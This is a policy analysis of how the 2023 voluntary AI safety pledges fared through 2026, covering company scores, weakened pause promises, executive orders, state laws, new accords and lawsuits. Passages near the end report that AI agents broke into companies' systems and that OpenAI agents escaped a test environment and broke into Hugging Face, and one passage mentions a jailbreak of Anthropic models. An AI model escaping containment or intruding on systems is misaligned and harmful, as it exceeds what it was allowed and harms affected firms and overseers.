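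OpenAI's poor showing on the transparency index is consistent with its first place in Wang and colleagues' study, because the index also covers subjects the pledges left out, such as the data and computing power used to train a model. A company can therefore keep most of its promises to the White House while disclosing little about how it builds its models.

Some of the companies' newer safety policies are more specific about pledge 2. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. On sharing information with governments and other companies, Anthropic scored 90% and Amazon 75%, while seven developers scored 25% or less. These scores rate written promises, so a high score doesn't prove that a company keeps them.

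The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most recent grades, which seven outside experts awarded based on evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The index leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, and much of it covers topics outside the pledges, such as military work and plans for controlling superhuman AI.

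The index's findings are often positive where it overlaps with the pledges. The institute credits OpenAI with strong external testing, Google DeepMind with strong watermarking, and Meta with a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks. Its most serious criticism concerns promises the companies made later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised in their own safety policies to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. By 2026 all four had weakened or dropped these promises, and some had made them depend on what competitors did.

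The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of the graders share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. A different panel might well have given higher grades. The finding about pauses depends less on the graders' outlook because it concerns changes in company policies.

### Did the companies avoid costly promises?

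Wang and colleagues scored only commitments the companies had already made, so the scores can't directly test Kak's fourth objection, which is about business models. They can test the weaker prediction that companies will carry out the cheap parts of a promise and neglect the expensive ones.

Pledge 2 offers the neatest comparison:

| Part of pledge 2 | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
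| Join a forum for sharing standards and information | 16 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

Every company got the first point by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the last point, by agreeing to let the institute test their models. In their public reporting, all sixteen companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attributed the reporting of capabilities to market forces, since capabilities help to sell a model.

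This fits Kak's prediction, but on balance the scores support it only weakly, because cost doesn't explain everything. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which must be far cheaper than a thorough red-teaming programme. Twelve of the sixteen reported their models' limitations, although this is not good publicity. A company's size and the relevance of the pledges to its business probably matter too. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all large or well-funded developers that can pay people to write safety documents, averaged 74%. The other ten companies, some of which barely build models, averaged 41%. Palantir told the Brennan Center that its business did not focus on foundation models, the general-purpose systems that most of the pledges address.

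The pause promises are a better test, because a company that stops work on a model could lose the market to a rival. Kak would presumably have expected companies to refuse, but four of the seven signatories volunteered such promises. Kak was mostly right about whether the promises would last, because the companies backed away from them as the thresholds became relevant to real products. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI now say they support having the option of a pause, but only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time.

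Competition may explain this better than bad faith. Harris (2024), a former member of Meta's responsible AI staff, gave the US Senate an example from social media. In 2018 Facebook cut back on viral videos to improve the time people spent on the site, TikTok filled the gap, and Facebook later brought in much the same videos to win back its users. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety: when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. If that is right, even a company that sincerely wants to keep a costly promise may not be able to afford to do so alone.

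In at least one clear exception, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. So a company will sometimes accept a loss to keep a limit it has set itself. However, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually given up earlier bans on military uses. Anthropic's refusal also did not address its market power, which Kak had complained was missing from the list.

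## What law and enforcement did after 2023

The White House had called the pledges a first step towards binding obligations. Three months later, on 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The order required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and what their red-teaming had found. No publicly known model had passed that threshold at the time. The requirements overlapped substantially with pledges 1, 2 and 3, so part of the voluntary list became compulsory for the largest future models.

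The order required companies only to report, so a company whose model did badly in red-teaming had to hand over the results but could still release the model. Its provisions on discrimination, privacy and competition were mostly instructions to federal agencies. Myers West nevertheless welcomed it, telling NBC News that it was "great to see the White House set the tone" on labour, civil rights, privacy and competition, according to the AI Now Institute. Kak had complained three months earlier that discrimination and competition were missing from the pledges.

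Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. The compulsory reporting therefore lasted less than fifteen months. The pledges remained in place on paper because they were the companies' own promises, which Trump could not revoke.

### The Senate forums and the 2025 action plan

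Congress moved more slowly. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door "insight forums" on AI. Technology executives, union leaders and civil rights leaders attended, a wider group than in the talks that produced the pledges. In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap that called for $32 billion in public money for AI research and development and left committees to draft the laws.

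Kak and Myers West responded that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". They argued that legislators already had plenty of evidence and ideas, and that the forums had diverted the momentum for regulation into a process dominated by industry. They also feared that the research money would strengthen the companies that own AI infrastructure. Neither of them seems to have called the 2023 pledges a stalling tactic.

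The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved further from what AI Now wanted. It recommended cutting regulation and told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden, in case they burdened AI innovation. The day before, more than 90 organisations had launched a competing "People's AI Action Plan", according to AI Now's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*. AI Now helped to organise it. In an AI Now statement, Myers West said the official plan "was written by and for tech billionaires".

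### State laws and attempts to block them

Several states passed binding rules. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, and Anthropic was the first major AI laboratory to endorse it, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

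These laws mainly address catastrophic risks, so they leave out most of what Kak had asked for. California's and New York's also rely heavily on disclosure. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, the legislators behind all three laws publicly urged AI companies to slow down (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, 2026). Their laws did not let the states order a slowdown, which gave them more reason to ask for one.

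Federal politicians repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 Kak testified that states were stepping up where Congress would not, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Testifies Before the House Committee* (2025). The next day the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban from the bill. Later that year supporters of a ban tried to attach one to a defence spending bill, according to the AI Now Institute, and in December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The agencies were slow to produce the documents he had asked for, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*.

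The next federal proposals combined new duties for AI developers with a ban on some state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also suspend state laws on model development for three years, including the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It would not affect state privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws. In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, which Congress has not passed.

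Whether any of these measures could trigger the expiry clause in the pledges is partly a matter of interpretation:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Could it end the pledges? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Arguably, for testing, security and public reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, due to start January 2027 | Arguably, for the same subjects |
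| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Arguably, for safety |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, not passed | Perhaps, if it becomes law |

None of the state laws covers all eight pledges. The European Union's AI Act comes closer on some points. Since August 2025 it has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. When European negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, Kak called it a "crucial counterpoint" to that year's "weak voluntary proposals," according to the AI Now Institute. But the pledges came from an American president, and nothing in them suggests a European law would replace them.

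The companies do not seem to have treated the 2023 executive order as a replacement for the pledges, since Apple signed them nine months after the order. No signatory appears to have announced that a law has ended its pledges.

### Voluntary agreements return

By 2026 the federal government was again relying on voluntary promises. In June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. About two weeks later, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei refused, and the government imposed export controls on the models. Anthropic then removed public access to both worldwide because it could not block foreign users alone. The government fully lifted the controls on 30 June.

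Lau and colleagues quote Trahan's complaint about the episode: "No law. No process. No oversight." The government had shown that it could force a company to act without new legislation, but it did so through private negotiation rather than the public deliberation Kak had wanted. Anthropic itself had asked for something more formal, and Amodei had just proposed compulsory third-party testing, with governments able to block dangerous releases.

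On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies included Nvidia, xAI and four that had signed the 2023 pledges: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The promise of an outside auditor goes beyond the 2023 text.

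The new accord is weaker than the 2023 text on moving toward legislation, because it says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start", much as the Biden White House had described the pledges three years earlier.

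Wheeler (2026) argued in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. But Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it a positive step in many ways, though it left questions unanswered.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily halted the training of its strongest models that September and promised, as Anthropic had, to slow down. This was a much bigger sacrifice than anything in the accord. It is a better counterexample to Kak's fourth objection than Microsoft's support for licensing in 2023, because a company that pauses can lose its lead. But OpenAI acted after serious security incidents and under heavy public pressure, and it was free to end the pause.

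The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed in November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked force. It has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and "where appropriate" gives companies the same kind of discretion over testing as the September 2023 version of the pledges. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) recognises that no state or company can manage all the risks alone, but signing is voluntary.

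AI Now's view of such agreements has hardly changed. In September 2026 Kak called for "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job", according to the AI Now Institute. The institute reported the same month that its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said letting companies report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest, and that its researcher Boyan Milanov said self-regulation would never be reliable enough to replace proper safety. In October Alli Finn, AI Now's director of community partnerships, criticised a proposed AI pledge for the COP31 climate summit because signatories would choose their own steps. "We can't trust them to grade their own homework," Finn said, according to AI Now Institute's *Press*. Biden's chief of staff had used almost the same words to promote the original pledges in 2023.

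### Did the pledges delay legislation?

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI since July 2023. Its most notable AI-related statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The promised federal rules have not arrived, but their absence does not show that the pledges delayed them.

There is little direct evidence that the 2023 voluntary commitments held back regulation. No legislator is known to have opposed a bill because the commitments made it unnecessary. The White House issued its executive order on AI three months after announcing them, and California, New York and Illinois all passed laws while they were nominally in effect. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, although there were no comparable pledges that could explain that failure.

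Causes other than the pledges seem sufficient to explain the lack of federal AI legislation. Trump opposes such legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that consensus was "elusive" and that technical progress had made earlier proposals obsolete, according to Duball. AI companies have also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund that opposes state AI rules, had raised more than $100 million by late 2025, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The industry would have had less need for such a fund if the pledges had been enough to keep legislators from acting.

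The suspicion is more plausible for the 2026 accord. The companies signed it the same month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Duball described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation. But Trump had opposed such legislation before anyone signed, so the accord may have resulted from the deadlock rather than caused it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A binding AI law would still need some Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

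### Competition

A deal between two signatories soon illustrated Kak's complaint that the pledges left out competition. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely to license Inflection's models. Both companies had signed the pledges eight months earlier, but the pledges did not cover deals of this kind.

The FTC reportedly examined whether Microsoft had structured its hiring deal with Inflection to avoid a merger review, but no case seems to have followed. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the hiring counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter much.

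The FTC also studied the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. In January 2024 it demanded information from Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every company in the study had signed the voluntary commitments or owned a signatory. A year later FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which found that developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and that the investors gained rights to sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for rivals to obtain computing power and talent, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

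The Zero Trust framework would have banned these relationships, and no American law has come close to doing so. Competition cases against signatories over other products have had mixed results. Meta won an antitrust ruling in November 2025, and in September 2026 a judge refused to break up Google's advertising technology business. Some legislators have been trying to make it easier for AI companies to cooperate. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would settle how antitrust law applies when companies share information about frontier risks. That would help companies keep pledge 2, but it would not address the market power that worried Kak.

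### Discrimination and privacy

Existing law did more here than the pledges. In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. It alleged that the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The FTC used its ordinary powers, as the Zero Trust framework had urged, against a company that had never signed the pledges.

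A case against Workday, which sells hiring software, may matter more for AI. Job applicants allege that its screening tools discriminated against them. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of their claims proceed under federal age and disability law and California's employment law, but she dismissed a newly added claim of racial discrimination on procedural grounds. Workday denies the allegations and says its customers control hiring decisions. If the applicants win, the seller of a biased hiring tool could be liable as well as the employer, which would fill one of the gaps the pledges leave.

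Federal policy has moved the other way. The Trump administration rescinded guidance affirming that federal law applies to decisions made with AI. In its July 2026 proposal, the FTC warned that designing a chatbot to avoid discriminatory outputs could itself be deceptive, and suggested that complying with Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law might expose a company to federal liability. Nonnecke had hoped that the FTC would use deception law against companies that broke their pledges. Under this proposal, a company could instead be accused of deception for acting on the findings of the bias research it promised in pledge 7.

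Congress still has not passed a general privacy law. House Republicans introduced two bills to create a single national standard (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but neither has become law. California's privacy agency has adopted rules on risk assessments and automated decisions. As with frontier safety, Americans' privacy protection depends largely on the state they live in.

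### Enforcement in 2026

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

Nonnecke was therefore right that the FTC might use its consumer protection powers against AI companies. But the FTC has since lost its independence. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president may dismiss its commissioners at will, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is now a vice chair of Trump's AI task force, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

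States have gone further and sued OpenAI. Florida accused the company in June 2026 of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe while exposing children to harmful content, and later asked for an order barring the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. Eight more state attorneys general sued in October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, as Tech Policy Press (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

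California filed its own suit in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*). The case draws on a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). The pledges required companies to test models for hacking abilities but did not specify how to contain those tests.

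None of these actions is known to rely on the 2023 pledges. The FTC could still cite the pledges, since it has not made its case public. The state suits use the general approach Kelley Drye described in 2023, but they focus on OpenAI's public statements about its products rather than its promises to the president. A private class action over the Hugging Face incident relies on California's computer fraud law and, according to Duball, the state's frontier AI statute.
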